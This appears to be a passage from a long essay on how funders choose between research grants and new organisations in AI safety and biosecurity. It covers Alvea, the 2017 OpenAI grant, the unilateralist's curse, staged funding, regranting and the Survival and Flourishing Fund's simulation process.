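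About 50 people had worked there in all. A commenter with experience of charities found it extremely unusual for an organisation to stop before its money ran out, since many carry on with projects that their own staff privately doubt. Having investors may have helped, because they have a stronger claim to the remaining money than donors would.

Fish openly acknowledged the company's mistakes. It kept its large staff too long after the first sprint and later had to make two rounds of layoffs. It had hurriedly adopted an unusual ownership structure, which took up executives' time and made fundraising harder. It had also thought too little about what to do if the first sprint succeeded. Another former employee believed that more experienced staff would have prevented many of the errors, which is consistent with Sempere's audit.

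Alvea left behind mostly expertise. Its former head of research now leads Panoplia Laboratories, a nonprofit that much of Alvea's science team joined. Panoplia's *Design and testing of broad-spectrum antivirals* describes a search for medicines that could prevent most respiratory infections and that countries could stockpile before a pandemic. Panoplia has raised $150,000 for the research costs of a $300,000 project. Other staff went on to work on ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs, or on what AI regulators could learn from the regulation of medicines. Fish thinks the staff's professional growth may be Alvea's greatest long-term effect. That is plausible, but those people would have learned something in other jobs too.

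A grant to a university laboratory would have been a poor way to get a vaccine out during the Omicron wave, because a laboratory probably couldn't have hired 35 people in eight weeks. It would have been better suited to Alvea's second project, an inhaled vaccine. That project needed slow work on unproven technologies, and its four-month target made sense only if the work was nearly finished. The American government awarded SRI, a nonprofit research institute, $4.95m over four years to develop antiviral drugs, slightly less than Open Philanthropy put into Alvea in May 2022 alone. The similar sums don't show which produced more, but a donor who wanted the inhaled vaccine's technologies could have paid for several years of research on them.

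Open Philanthropy had already tried a middle course between funding research and funding founders. Its *Icosavax — COVID-19 Vaccine Development* records that in August 2020 it invested $6.5m in Icosavax, a vaccine company whose founders were academics it had supported before. The scientists had therefore worked on the technology at a university before anyone built a company around it, whereas Alvea started as a company and then looked for technologies that were ready.

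### What a fair comparison would need

Open Philanthropy gave Alvea about 250 times as much as the average grant in Sempere's audit, so comparing Alvea's failure with the results of small research grants is unfair to founders. A fair comparison would use every grant of similar size that one funder made in the same period, such as all grants between $100,000 and $500,000 in 2023 and 2024. Someone who didn't know the outcomes would label each grant as research or practical work. Mixed cases such as Timaeus need a third label, or both sides will claim the successes.

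Funders would also have to write down what they expect from each grant, and by when, before they pay it. For old grants, an evaluator could take the expected result from the original application. Evaluators should check research and practical projects on the same schedule, and more than once. Bostrom's book on AI was unfinished after two years and would have looked like a disappointment, whereas Alvea would have looked like a triumph after six months.

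A project can meet its aim without achieving anything valuable, so an outside panel should also judge how much each result mattered. To estimate what would have happened without the money, the evaluators could follow applicants who narrowly missed out. A funder could improve this comparison by choosing at random among the applications it finds hardest to decide between. If some recipients can't be found, the evaluators should keep them in the total and report the highest and lowest possible success rates, as one can with Sempere's six unknowns.

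The study would need many more than 23 grants to compare the success rates of research and practical projects reliably. If half of research projects and 65% of practical ones met their aims, it would need about 170 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 23 grants split evenly between two equally successful groups, chance alone would produce a gap of 30 percentage points or more roughly one time in seven.

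Rare hits make the problem worse. If one grant in 50 does most of the good, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no hits. So even a study of 340 grants might show which kind of project more often delivers what was promised, but not which does more good.

Spending two days evaluating each of the 340 grants would take one person about three years and cost perhaps $300,000, which is small beside the $1bn that Coefficient expects to commit to AI in 2026. Access to records is a bigger obstacle, because evaluators would need the original applications and the names of people who narrowly missed out, which only the funders have.

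## Whether new organisations can make the risk worse

Alvea spent millions of dollars on a vaccine that it later dropped, but it probably didn't make a pandemic any more likely. Some projects do more harm than that. An investor who puts $1m into a start-up can't lose more than $1m, so it makes sense to back bold founders and let one success pay for the failures. One of Ryan Kidd's critics argued that donors shouldn't copy this approach, because an AI safety organisation has no such limit on the damage it can do.

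In the earlier example of hits-based giving, one success among ten $1m grants did $30m worth of good. If one of the nine failures had done $25m worth of harm, the ten grants together would have done $5m worth of net good, half of what they cost. A donor who recorded the harmful grant as an ordinary failure would still believe the ten had done $30m worth of good.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

The most disputed grant of this kind went to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory just over a year old. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing to support the whole laboratory. It recommended $30m over three years. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee its safety and governance work with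 one other director.

This was a very large sum for the field. By comparison, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records a grant of $3.75m, also over three years, to a nonprofit devoted to AI safety research.

Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not the money. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also thought a close relationship would help it respond to events it couldn't predict, and might make safety work more respectable among AI researchers. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for more research on alignment and future policy problems.

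Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisers when it named OpenAI and DeepMind as the two companies or laboratories most worth getting close to. Readers who knew of these ties could discount that judgement, but the disclosure didn't give them a second opinion from people with no connection to OpenAI.

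Hoffman (2017) was among the critics who objected immediately. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, he calculated that the grant was larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that the money meant little to OpenAI and that the real benefit was the endorsement of a funder known for worrying about AI. He may have been right about the endorsement, but the money was significant. OpenAI's tax return, *Form 990 (2017)*, lists programme expenses of about $28.5m for the year, and $10m is 35% of that.

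### Judging the grant by what OpenAI became

Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would matter. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the organisation formed a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and converted it into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chairman, Taylor, put the nonprofit's stake at about $130bn at the time of the conversion. It is much harder to say whether the grant made OpenAI safer or only helped it grow.

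The best argument for the grant is that it gave someone worried about catastrophe a say in an important company while the company was still small. When Elon Musk left the board in early 2018, OpenAI listed four remaining directors, including Karnofsky. A participant in a 2023 forum discussion, *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs...*, thought the grant was quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made, because the seat had led OpenAI to take alignment more seriously. Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023. He agreed that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare, but thought OpenAI was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He was defending his own decision, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, had by then co-founded OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

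Another participant thought the grant had succeeded when OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to alignment in July 2023. The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. A sceptic in the discussion said the computation used to train AI models was growing 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's supply grew at that rate, the promised amount would be less than 0.1% of it four years later. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for the work in May 2024, after both its leaders left.

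Critics believe the grant helped to start a dangerous race. It gave OpenAI money to expand and gave people who feared AI a reason to work there. The influence it secured didn't last. Karnofsky left the board in autumn 2021, citing the conflict of interest with Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, had joined in September, and Loeber guesses in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* that Karnofsky picked her to succeed him. In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and she left the board. One defender replied that bettors at first saw a substantial chance that Altman would stay out, so nobody could have known in 2017 that the board would lose.

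The participants also disagreed about how to weigh speed against safety. One supposed that the grant had made the race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, and called that an amazingly good trade. Another leaned towards thinking that a 0.1% speed-up would do more harm than the extra focus did good. Over ten years, a 0.001% speed-up is less than an hour and a 0.1% speed-up is under four days. These figures were assumptions, as nobody had measured the speed-up or the change of focus.

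### Why the grant's own effect is hard to isolate

The grant's effect depends on how OpenAI would have fared without it. A participant in another discussion compared OpenAI's early research to drawing from an urn, where each draw cost $1m and had a 1% chance of producing a result impressive enough to attract big investors. On its own, $30m would buy a 26% chance of at least one such result. If OpenAI could have raised $100m anyway, the extra $30m would raise its chance from 63% to 73%. If it could have raised $1bn, the grant would make almost no difference to that chance.

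OpenAI's first backers had announced up to $1bn in commitments, though it is unclear how much they would have paid. Someone close to the funder, who had reread messages from the time, thought it was effectively certain that OpenAI would have started without the grant. This person thought it would probably have raised its next round and set up its for-profit company sooner. They also called the urn a bad analogy, because investors will often pay for a good story and smaller signs of progress.

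The grant's effect on people is even harder to trace. One participant in the 2023 discussion guessed that staff with ties to effective altruism had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, but thought that most of them would have worked at OpenAI even without the grant. Some of those people later left to found Anthropic, so a full account would also have to include Anthropic's effects.

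Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership led to concrete changes at OpenAI. That was the right question, but board discussions are confidential, and people familiar with them have been unsure what they may legally reveal. Outsiders know much more about OpenAI's growth than about whether Karnofsky changed its decisions, so they should hesitate to call the grant a triumph or a disaster. The case does show that influence bought with a three-year grant can disappear while the organisation keeps growing.

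### Other routes to harm

A safety grant can backfire most directly by speeding up a dangerous technology. Training programmes can do so indirectly, by preparing people who then join the work the donor fears. One commenter on Kidd's essay spent much of 2018 to 2020 helping to recruit people through workshops. The clearest change the commenter saw was in a participant who arrived with little interest in AI safety and left saying they would work on it. A few months later, that participant quit a job outside machine learning to work on making AI more capable at OpenAI.

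This is an anecdote about one person, and the commenter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm. But it shows why a programme's influence on careers can't simply be counted as a benefit. Suppose a programme leads 20 people to do useful safety work and five to speed up dangerous AI. If each of the five does four times as much harm as each of the 20 does good, the programme has no net benefit. The commenter added that organisers know little about the people they influence, and that the people easiest to persuade may also be the most confused about what would help.

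Research organisations train people too. In 2025 former employees of Epoch AI founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work.

A project can also discredit its cause. If a campaign group exaggerates a danger, officials may become less willing to listen to others who warn of it. The failed dismissal of Altman may have done some similar damage, since two of the directors who voted for it had ties to effective altruism. At least one person in that movement thought the directors had hurt the movement's standing with OpenAI's leaders.

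Finally, a weak team can take the place of a better one. For example, Mark Sykes believed that B612's promise of a free telescope had delayed NASA's. The earlier comparison of a founder with a hire assumed that anyone else who started the same organisation would do it equally well, so the founders got credit for 12 units of work a year. If the other team would have done twice as much, the credit falls to 4. A poor first attempt may also discourage the people a better team would need. AI companies that had a bad experience with one incident-reporting service might refuse to join another.

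### The unilateralist's curse

Even careful donors can fund harmful projects too often if each of them can act alone. Suppose a project would do slightly more harm than good, and several funders each estimate its value with some error. Their average estimate may be correct, but the project needs only one grant, so it goes ahead if the most optimistic funder thinks it will do more good than harm. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

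If five independent funders each have a 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project, there is a 41% chance that at least one approves it (1 − 0.9⁵). With ten funders, the chance rises to 65%. New funders would therefore let more harmful projects through even if they were all as careful as the existing ones.

Requiring more than one funder to approve a project would reduce the problem, but it would also stop some good projects. Suppose each of the five has a 60% chance of approving a good project:

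| Approvals needed | Chance a harmful project goes ahead | Chance a good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 99% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 91% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 68% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 8% |

If 10 of every 100 proposals are harmful, asking for a second approval stops about three harmful projects and about seven good ones. That is worthwhile only if a typical harmful project does more than twice as much harm as a typical good one does good. This is probably not true of most training courses or software tools, but it might be true of a new AI laboratory.

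The table assumes that the funders make their mistakes independently. In practice they talk to each other, read the same forums and sometimes get their money from the same billionaire. If all five always made the same mistakes, a harmful project would have a 10% chance of going ahead however many approvals it needed. Funders who want an independent check therefore need an opinion from someone who relies on different sources. They would also benefit from knowing who had already turned a project down and why, since four refusals would give the fifth funder good reason to doubt its own favourable judgement.

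### Harm from published research

Putting research first can also make the risk worse. Findings are easy to copy, which is an advantage when they are useful but a danger when they could help someone cause a catastrophe. Once thousands of people have read a dangerous method, nobody can withdraw it, whereas a donor can stop funding a harmful organisation.

In 2011 two teams of university scientists, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The National Institutes of Health funded both teams. That December, the American government's biosecurity advisory board recommended that journals leave out details that would let others repeat the work.

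Supporters of publication argued that the results would help health agencies recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses and prepare vaccines. Opponents feared that someone would use the methods to make a weapon, or that a laboratory would release such a virus by accident. Flu researchers paused this kind of work in January 2012. In March the board considered revised papers and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full within about three months.

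No known attack or outbreak has come from either paper, but that is weak evidence that they are safe, because the danger may be rare and could last as long as people can read them. The dispute also shows how the unilateralist's curse applies to research. If several laboratories can make the same dangerous discovery, the one least worried about publishing it decides for everyone. The journals and the advisory board provided a check in this case, but only after the experiments were complete. A donor can ask about publication before paying for the work, when it is still easy to choose a safer experiment.

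Safety research can also make a dangerous technology more useful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Amodei, published a method for training AI systems on how people judged the systems' behaviour, hoping it would help make AI do what people want. OpenAI later used a version of the method to train ChatGPT, whose success drew far more money into AI. Encouraging alignment research was one of Karnofsky's aims on the board, so even clear success at this might have sped up the race.

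### Small projects and the cost of caution

Kidd replied to his critic that most AI safety start-ups are too weak to do much damage. Companies already spend enormous sums on making AI more capable, so a small organisation that accidentally helps them will hardly speed them up. He made exceptions for new companies building the most advanced AI models and for advocacy groups that behave badly, and thought Mechanize might be another exception.

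His reply is convincing on the risk of speeding up AI. An extra $1m makes almost no difference to an industry that spends hundreds of billions a year, but it can pay for a large share of the work on a neglected safety problem. His reply is less convincing on reputations and occupied niches, because a small group can do the most damage where few others are working. If only one organisation advises a government on AI risk, it can spoil that government's opinion of the whole subject, even on a budget of $200,000.

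The reply also doesn't cover large grants. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind may give a single organisation $200m or more. A donor who hopes a grant of that size will make an organisation strong enough to reduce a global risk can't also assume that the organisation is too weak to cause harm.

Too much caution also does harm, though the harm is harder to see. Critics can name the funder of a harmful project, as they have with OpenAI, but usually nobody finds out what a rejected project would have achieved, so a donor who cares about reputation will tend to reject too many good ones. In the debate over the workshops, one participant couldn't imagine humanity surviving advanced AI unless many people first learned of the danger, and expected that many early attempts to help would go wrong.

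Karnofsky said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a funder should study the possible harms of a big decision until further study stops being worth the effort, then go ahead if the benefits still seem larger. That is sensible when the funder can stop later, which is one reason many funders prefer short grants with frequent checks. A funder should study longer before paying for something it can't undo, such as a dangerous publication or a laboratory that will soon be able to raise billions from others.

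## How a funder can decide

A funder usually has to choose between a study and a new organisation before either has a record that anyone can check. Much of the disagreement between supporters of research and supporters of founders turns on facts about the particular proposal. A funder can ask about those facts in this order:

1. Does anyone know the next useful step?
2. Who else would pay for it?
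3. Is there a team able to do it?
4. When must the result arrive?
5. What harm could follow?
6. What would show failure early?

Suppose a donor wants a device that detects whether a data centre is using its AI chips for a training run that a treaty forbids. If two well-informed engineers would tell a founder to build different designs, the donor should pay engineers to test both for a few months. If they would recommend the same design, the donor should fund a founder to build it, because another study would only delay the work.

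The donor should then look for other buyers. AI developers have little reason to buy a device that could expose them, and governments may not want it until they have signed a treaty. If the device would also protect a company's models from theft, companies might pay for most of it.

The team needs someone who understands chips and someone who can run an organisation. A donor who finds only the chip expert could pay for a post at an existing laboratory while looking for a manager. Timing also matters, because even a perfect device may be worth very little if it arrives two years after the negotiations.

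A device that cheaters could fool would give governments false confidence, and one that leaked trade secrets might turn companies against all inspections. The donor could learn about both dangers early by paying skilled attackers to try to defeat a prototype. The sensible first grant here is probably for a short technical study by people who might later found the organisation.

The order saves effort because there is little point in searching for a founder before anyone knows what they should build, or in planning an elaborate test of a project that a company would fund anyway.

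### A rough calculation

When two options cost the same, a funder can combine most of the answers in one formula:

value = *t* × *p* × *B* × *c* − *q* × *H*

Here *t* is the chance that the result arrives in time, *p* is the chance that the work succeeds, and *B* is the benefit if it does. The counterfactual share, *c*, is the fraction of the benefit that would not have happened without the grant. Finally, *q* is the chance of harm, and *H* is the size of that harm.

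The numbers below are invented. They describe a research grant that is fairly likely to do a modest amount of good, and a new project that will probably fail but could do three times as much.

| | Research | New project |
|---|---|---|
| *t* if the danger is near | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| *t* if the danger is distant | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| *p* | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| *B* | 10 | 30 |
| *c* | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| *q* | 0 | 0.05 |
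| *H* | 0 | 20 |
| **Value if the danger is near** | **1.2** | **1.88** |
| **Value if the danger is distant** | **2.4** | **2.42** |

If the danger is near, the project's expected benefit is 0.8 × 0.15 × 30 × 0.8 = 2.88 and its expected harm is 0.05 × 20 = 1, which leaves a net benefit of 1.88. This makes the project clearly better than the research, but the two are practically equal if the danger is distant.

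The result depends heavily on *q*, the chance of harm. If *q* is 10% instead of 5%, the project's value falls to 0.88 if the danger is near and 1.42 if it is distant, so research is the better choice in both cases. The two options break even when *q* is about 8% for a near danger and 5% for a distant one. Hardly anyone can tell a 5% chance of harm from a 10% chance by reading a proposal, so a donor who got these numbers should find out more about the possible harm before considering anything else.

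The formula also counts all of the project's possible harm against it. A funder who believes someone else would have started the same project and done the same harm can multiply the harm by *c* as well, which would raise the project's value for a near danger from 1.88 to 2.08.

A more serious omission is that research can improve later projects. Suppose the danger is distant and the project has a 10% chance of doing harm. If successful research would cut that chance to 5%, the project's value would rise by 1. The research has a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of succeeding in time, and the grant deserves 60% of the credit, so this adds 0.24 to the grant's value. If ten such projects would use the finding, it adds 2.4, which doubles the grant's value. But those projects must start after the finding appears or still be able to change course when it does.

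Projects can help research too, for example by showing which theoretical problems come up in practice. The formula also leaves out this effect and the possibility that both options need the same scarce people. A funder who scores a hundred proposals and picks the highest will often pick one that somebody overestimated. The scores are more useful for finding which guess a decision depends on than for ranking proposals that differ by a few per cent.

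### When the danger may be near

In the invented example, the research is worth twice as much if the danger is distant rather than near, but the project is worth only 29% more. The research is slow, so it benefits much more from extra time.

Even a funder who expects transformative AI soon may do better to fund research. A six-month study may be finished long before a new institute has hired its staff, and B612 spent years on a telescope that it never built. The funder should estimate *t* for each proposal instead of assuming that practical work is quicker.

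Funders can often decide without knowing how near the danger is. With a 5% chance of harm, the project in the example is at least slightly better whether the danger is near or distant. With an 8% chance, the project is worth 1.28 if the danger is near and 1.82 if it is distant. Research is then the better choice unless the funder is at least 88% sure that the danger is near.

In 2025, Coefficient Giving set up a team to work out what it should do if transformative AI arrives within a few years, while its other AI teams choose work that would suit a range of arrival dates. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking now expects transformative AI sooner than before, but thinks most of the work it funds is worth doing even if AI takes much longer. If that is right, changes in the forecast should affect the order in which proposals are funded more than which ones are funded.

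A funder that splits its budget this way gives up some value whichever forecast is correct, but avoids spending everything on research that arrives too late, or on hurried projects when there was time to prepare properly.

### Paying in stages

Staged funding starts with a small grant and adds larger ones only if the work goes well. Its value comes from the money the funder doesn't spend on projects that go badly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a funder is considering 100 projects at $10m each. Twenty would succeed and do $60m worth of good each, but the funder can't yet tell which. Funding them all would cost $1,000m and do $1,200m worth of good, a net gain of $200m.

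Now suppose the funder first gives each project $1m, then checks its progress. The check passes 16 of the 20 that would succeed and wrongly passes 20 of the 80 that would fail. The funder then pays the remaining $9m to each of those 36.

| Way of paying | Total cost | Good done | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the money at the start | $1,000m | $1,200m | $200m |
| In stages, with a good early check | $424m | $960m | $536m |
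| In stages, with a check no better than a coin toss | $550m | $600m | $50m |

The good check rejects four projects that would have succeeded, which loses $240m worth of good, but it saves the funder $576m by stopping 64 projects early. A coin toss stops half the failures but also half the successes, which leaves the funder worse off than if it had never checked.

Funding in stages therefore suits work that shows early signs of success or failure. After nine months, the founder of a security company should have a prototype for attackers to test. A theoretical researcher may only have a better understanding of why the first approach failed, which could be real progress or an excuse. A strict funder might well have given up on Bostrom's book on AI.

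Early reviews also favour questions with quick answers, and a funder may mistake the resulting small successes for evidence that its checks work. The Howard Hughes appointments took almost the opposite approach, with long terms and a lenient first review, and apparently had good results. Research that may take years to show results needs secure, long-term funding.

Some research suits a short first grant. The first grant to Timaeus had a clear question to answer, so a funder knew what to look for at the end. Funders can also stage support for people instead of projects, by trying out many researchers for a year and then funding the best for five years without a review. This works only if a year is long enough to recognise good researchers, who are easier to identify in experimental work than in theory.

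A funder that pays in stages should have someone other than the project's original backer judge each stage. It should also set aside money to close the organisation decently, perhaps three months' pay for the staff. Otherwise a founder with employees to protect has a strong reason to present a failure as a delay. If the project passes a stage, the next payment should arrive quickly, because a team that waits four months may lose the engineers who made it pass.

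### Too few people to choose

Few people estimate these chances for a living. A former Coefficient grantmaker guessed in March 2026, after only 20 minutes' work, that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worldwide worked full time on finding and judging AI safety grants. If they give away $1bn a year, that is $17m to $33m each.

The same person regularly saw promising proposals wait too long or get rejected because nobody had time to study them. Coefficient closed an open call for AI governance projects partly to give its staff more time to look for founders. Luke Muehlhauser said its hiring rounds had often ended with fewer new grantmakers than planned.

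Hiring more grantmakers would cost little compared with the money they handle. If a grantmaker costs $300,000 a year, including salary and overheads, and directs $30m in grants, they need to make those grants only 1% more valuable to be worth hiring.

The shortage may also affect which projects get money. Investigating a $100,000 grant can take nearly as long as investigating a $10m one, so busy grantmakers have a reason to favour large grants for organisations they already know. As of September, most of the grants over $20m that Coefficient Giving had made to reduce global catastrophic risks were from that calendar year. That fits this explanation, but Coefficient Giving also had much more money to give and wanted its grantees to grow.

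One critic, who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted the shortage was so severe. He could immediately name five organisations he thought could each use another $10m, and the fund's part-time evaluators move millions of dollars after a month or two of work. Muehlhauser answered that such groups might want money from other donors, or might have uses for it that fell below Coefficient's standard. Some had received a grant recently and others were waiting for review. He added that most of his team's new staff time would go into the slower work of creating missing organisations.

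His answer makes the shortage look real for new organisations but less convincing for established ones, which a part-time evaluator can often judge well enough. Coefficient is also limited in how quickly it can train people, since new graduates need experienced managers. By mid-October, a month after Coefficient had called staff time its main constraint, Manifund found no open roles on Coefficient's careers page. Coefficient may have filled its vacancies or run out of people to train the next group.

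### Habryka's case against professional grantmakers

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks that making grants should not be a specialised profession. He told Chen in 2026 that people who only make grants get no experience of the work they judge. In his view, Coefficient used to avoid this problem because many of its staff were also researchers who published their ideas, but it no longer does.

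Habryka also said that donors have trouble knowing which advisers to trust. A donor with a large fortune and little time has to rely on an adviser, but can't easily tell whether the adviser is picking the best grants or the ones that will please the donor. Advisers are then tempted to avoid anything strange, even when it is the best option. Many donors respond by hiring an old friend, who may be honest but know nothing about the subject. Habryka praised GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Coefficient grew, for earning donors' trust by publishing its reasoning in enough detail for them to check it.

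Habryka had a stake in the argument because he was planning a rival system, which became Lightcone Commons and charges donors fees of 5% on top of their grants. But even Coefficient's defenders support part of his complaint. The former grantmaker who described the shortage said that many of the most impressive successes were too sensitive to discuss publicly, so outsiders have to take them on trust.

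Some sensitive work does need a professional. A group that advises a government may tell a trusted funder what officials said, but it can't tell the public. Someone who has watched hundreds of grants succeed and fail should also learn from them, provided they go back and review the results. And few people with another job could spend three months planning an organisation, persuade someone to lead it and help that person hire. Coefficient's defenders often cite its first grant to the student project that became MATS, $250,000 in 2019, although that is one success chosen in hindsight.

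A donor could keep professional grantmakers and still meet much of Habryka's objection. Grantmakers could publish a short explanation of every large grant that isn't sensitive, along with a forecast that outsiders could check later. Funders could also hire researchers and founders as grantmakers for two or three years, expecting them to return to their own work afterward. Funders would lose some accumulated experience, but the people choosing grants would know more about what carrying them out is like.

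Professional grantmakers are most useful for large grants, for new organisations that somebody has to design, and for work that depends on confidential information. They are least useful for small grants to people they have never heard of.

### Regranting

Regranting lets a funder rely on people who already know the applicants. Most regrantors do this alongside another job. In 2025, Manifund had 13 regrantors who gave away $2m between them. It wants to raise $5m for a larger programme, in which 15 people with good records would start with $200,000 each and 20 others with $50,000 each.

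Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This is plausible because almost everyone who works in a field knows a few promising people whom funders have missed. Rob Long got $7,200 for research on AI consciousness because a regrantor, Joel Becker, noticed that Long wasn't sure whether to ask AI companies for help. A large funder would be very unlikely to investigate such a small grant.

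The argument is weaker for a regrantor's second or third $100,000, since the obvious candidates will already have money. A funder should therefore prefer many small budgets to a few large ones, and stage each regrantor's funding by raising the budget only when the earlier grants have turned out well.

Regrantors tend to fund people they know, and they can make grants without anyone else's approval. Publicly disclosing friendships helps with the first problem, but a project that might do serious harm needs a second opinion. Otherwise it can be funded by whichever regrantor most overestimates its value, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Regranting works best for small first grants that a funder can afford to lose, such as a few months of research or a founder's first prototype.

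### The simulation process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund combines the judgement of several evaluators without making them agree. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Habryka developed its method, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. The S stands for simulation. A round goes roughly as follows:

1. Organisations apply. Nearly all that reach the main round have first won a speculation grant, a quick grant from one of about 40 people who have budgets for the purpose.
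2. The funders choose evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders.
3. For each applicant they assess, recommenders draw a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do after the applicant has received any given amount.
4. Software simulates the result. Recommenders take turns in the simulation, and each turn gives a little money to whatever that recommender now values most.
5. The recommenders vote on which applications to discuss, argue about them, and revise their curves until the last meeting.
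6. The funders draw similar curves for the recommenders, which decide how much money goes through each one. They look at the grants that would follow and can change the amounts or withdraw.

An invented example shows why taking turns differs from averaging. Two recommenders have $200,000 each. The table shows how much each recommender values giving the first and second $100,000 to each of three applicants. Neither sees any value in giving an applicant a third $100,000.

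| Applicant | Recommender 1 | Recommender 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10, then 6 | 7, then 5 |
| Treaty tool | 0, then 0 | 8, then 2 |
| Training course | 5, then 4 | 6, then 5 |

Recommender 1 goes first and gives $100,000 to the laboratory. Recommender 2 now values another $100,000 for the laboratory at only 5 and the treaty tool at 8, and so funds the tool. Recommender 1 then gives the laboratory a second $100,000, and Recommender 2 funds the training course. The treaty tool gets $100,000 even though one recommender thinks it is worthless. If the fund had averaged the two sets of values, it would have given $200,000 each to the laboratory and the course, and nothing to the tool.

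The Survival and Flourishing Fund's process deliberately favours, in general, what at least one recommender is excited about over what all of them would accept (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). A few recommenders can therefore account for nearly all of a grant. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was to get about $1.6m, with 97% coming from a group of three recommenders and only $46,000 from the main group of six. That year the fund also allocated about a tenth of the money using a simulated recommender that averages everyone's opinions.

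The rule helps unusual projects, but it also gives a harmful one a better chance of finding a supporter. In 2026 the fund asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. Manifund reports that their advice isn't binding, so the check is mild. A funder could strengthen this check only for the few proposals that might do lasting damage.

Habryka thinks it is important that the funder decides last. Recommenders might leave out a good applicant because they expect someone else to fund them, and a funder who reads the recommenders' reasoning can notice this. Donors also see where their money would go before they commit it, so they need less trust than they would to set up a foundation. But a donor who can withdraw at the end is a risk for applicants, because applicants can't hire anyone until the round is over.

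The process is also under strain. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has been a recommender four times, described the 2026 round in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026). Recommenders had over 200 applications and were supposed to spend 30 hours on them, or about nine minutes each, before any meetings. He spent longer, sometimes several times longer, and still felt short of time. He remained positive about the process overall and thought it had more good opportunities than money to fund them.

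Lightcone Commons uses the same basic method but lets evaluators ignore subjects they don't know. This should give each application they assess more attention, though an unfashionable subject could end up with no evaluator. Evaluators, including Mowshowitz, receive 2% of the money that goes through them, which pays for their time but also gives them a reason to recommend spending it. The first round was expected to distribute about $45m, but no list of grants had appeared by 1 November.

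The simulation process suits donors who don't want to hire staff, and existing organisations whose value is disputed among informed people. It is poor at urgent work, because even quarterly rounds are slow for a founder with two weeks' money left. Speculation grants fill some of that gap, but applicants can't always count on them. Habryka said the fund had blocked them for advocacy groups in 2026, delaying what he guessed was $3m to $10m.

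### Open calls and prizes

Every method so far depends on somebody knowing the applicant or agreeing to consider them. An open call is the best way to find applicants the funder doesn't know. In 2026 the new funder grantmaking.ai, which Manifund houses, gave $1m to 33 projects chosen from 581 applications, an average of about $30,000 each. Reviewers endorsed 91 applications, so good proposals for grants of that size were not especially scarce.

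In an open call, people who get nothing do most of the application work. If each application took five hours, the 581 applicants spent about 2,900 hours competing for the $1m, or roughly 88 hours per grant. A funder can reduce this waste by starting with a short form and asking only likely winners for details. BlueDot's form for grants of up to $20,000 takes about 15 minutes. Open calls work well for small projects that reviewers can judge from a page or two, but badly for a $20m organisation whose success depends on one person's character.

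A prize pays for a result, so the funder doesn't have to guess which team will succeed. But it has to define success precisely enough that nobody can win with something useless. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has offered $5m to $20m for starting inspections in which AI companies help examine one another's safety under independent supervision. An outsider can check whether an inspection took place, but judging whether it was thorough will be harder.

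Entrants have to pay for the work before they can win the $20m. Large companies can afford that, but $20m is a small incentive for a company worth hundreds of billions. A new nonprofit might care very much about the money but be unable to afford the attempt. The fund has partly addressed this by saying it will also consider grants to people preparing inspections.

Funders can also award prizes for finished work. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down, has paid $75,000 for existing work. It also gave $132,000 in ordinary grants to eight of more than 100 applicants. A prize can't have prompted finished research unless the researcher expected to be paid, so it will mainly affect what people attempt next. People will work toward a future prize only if they believe the prizes will continue and can afford to work for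 a year without knowing whether they will win one.
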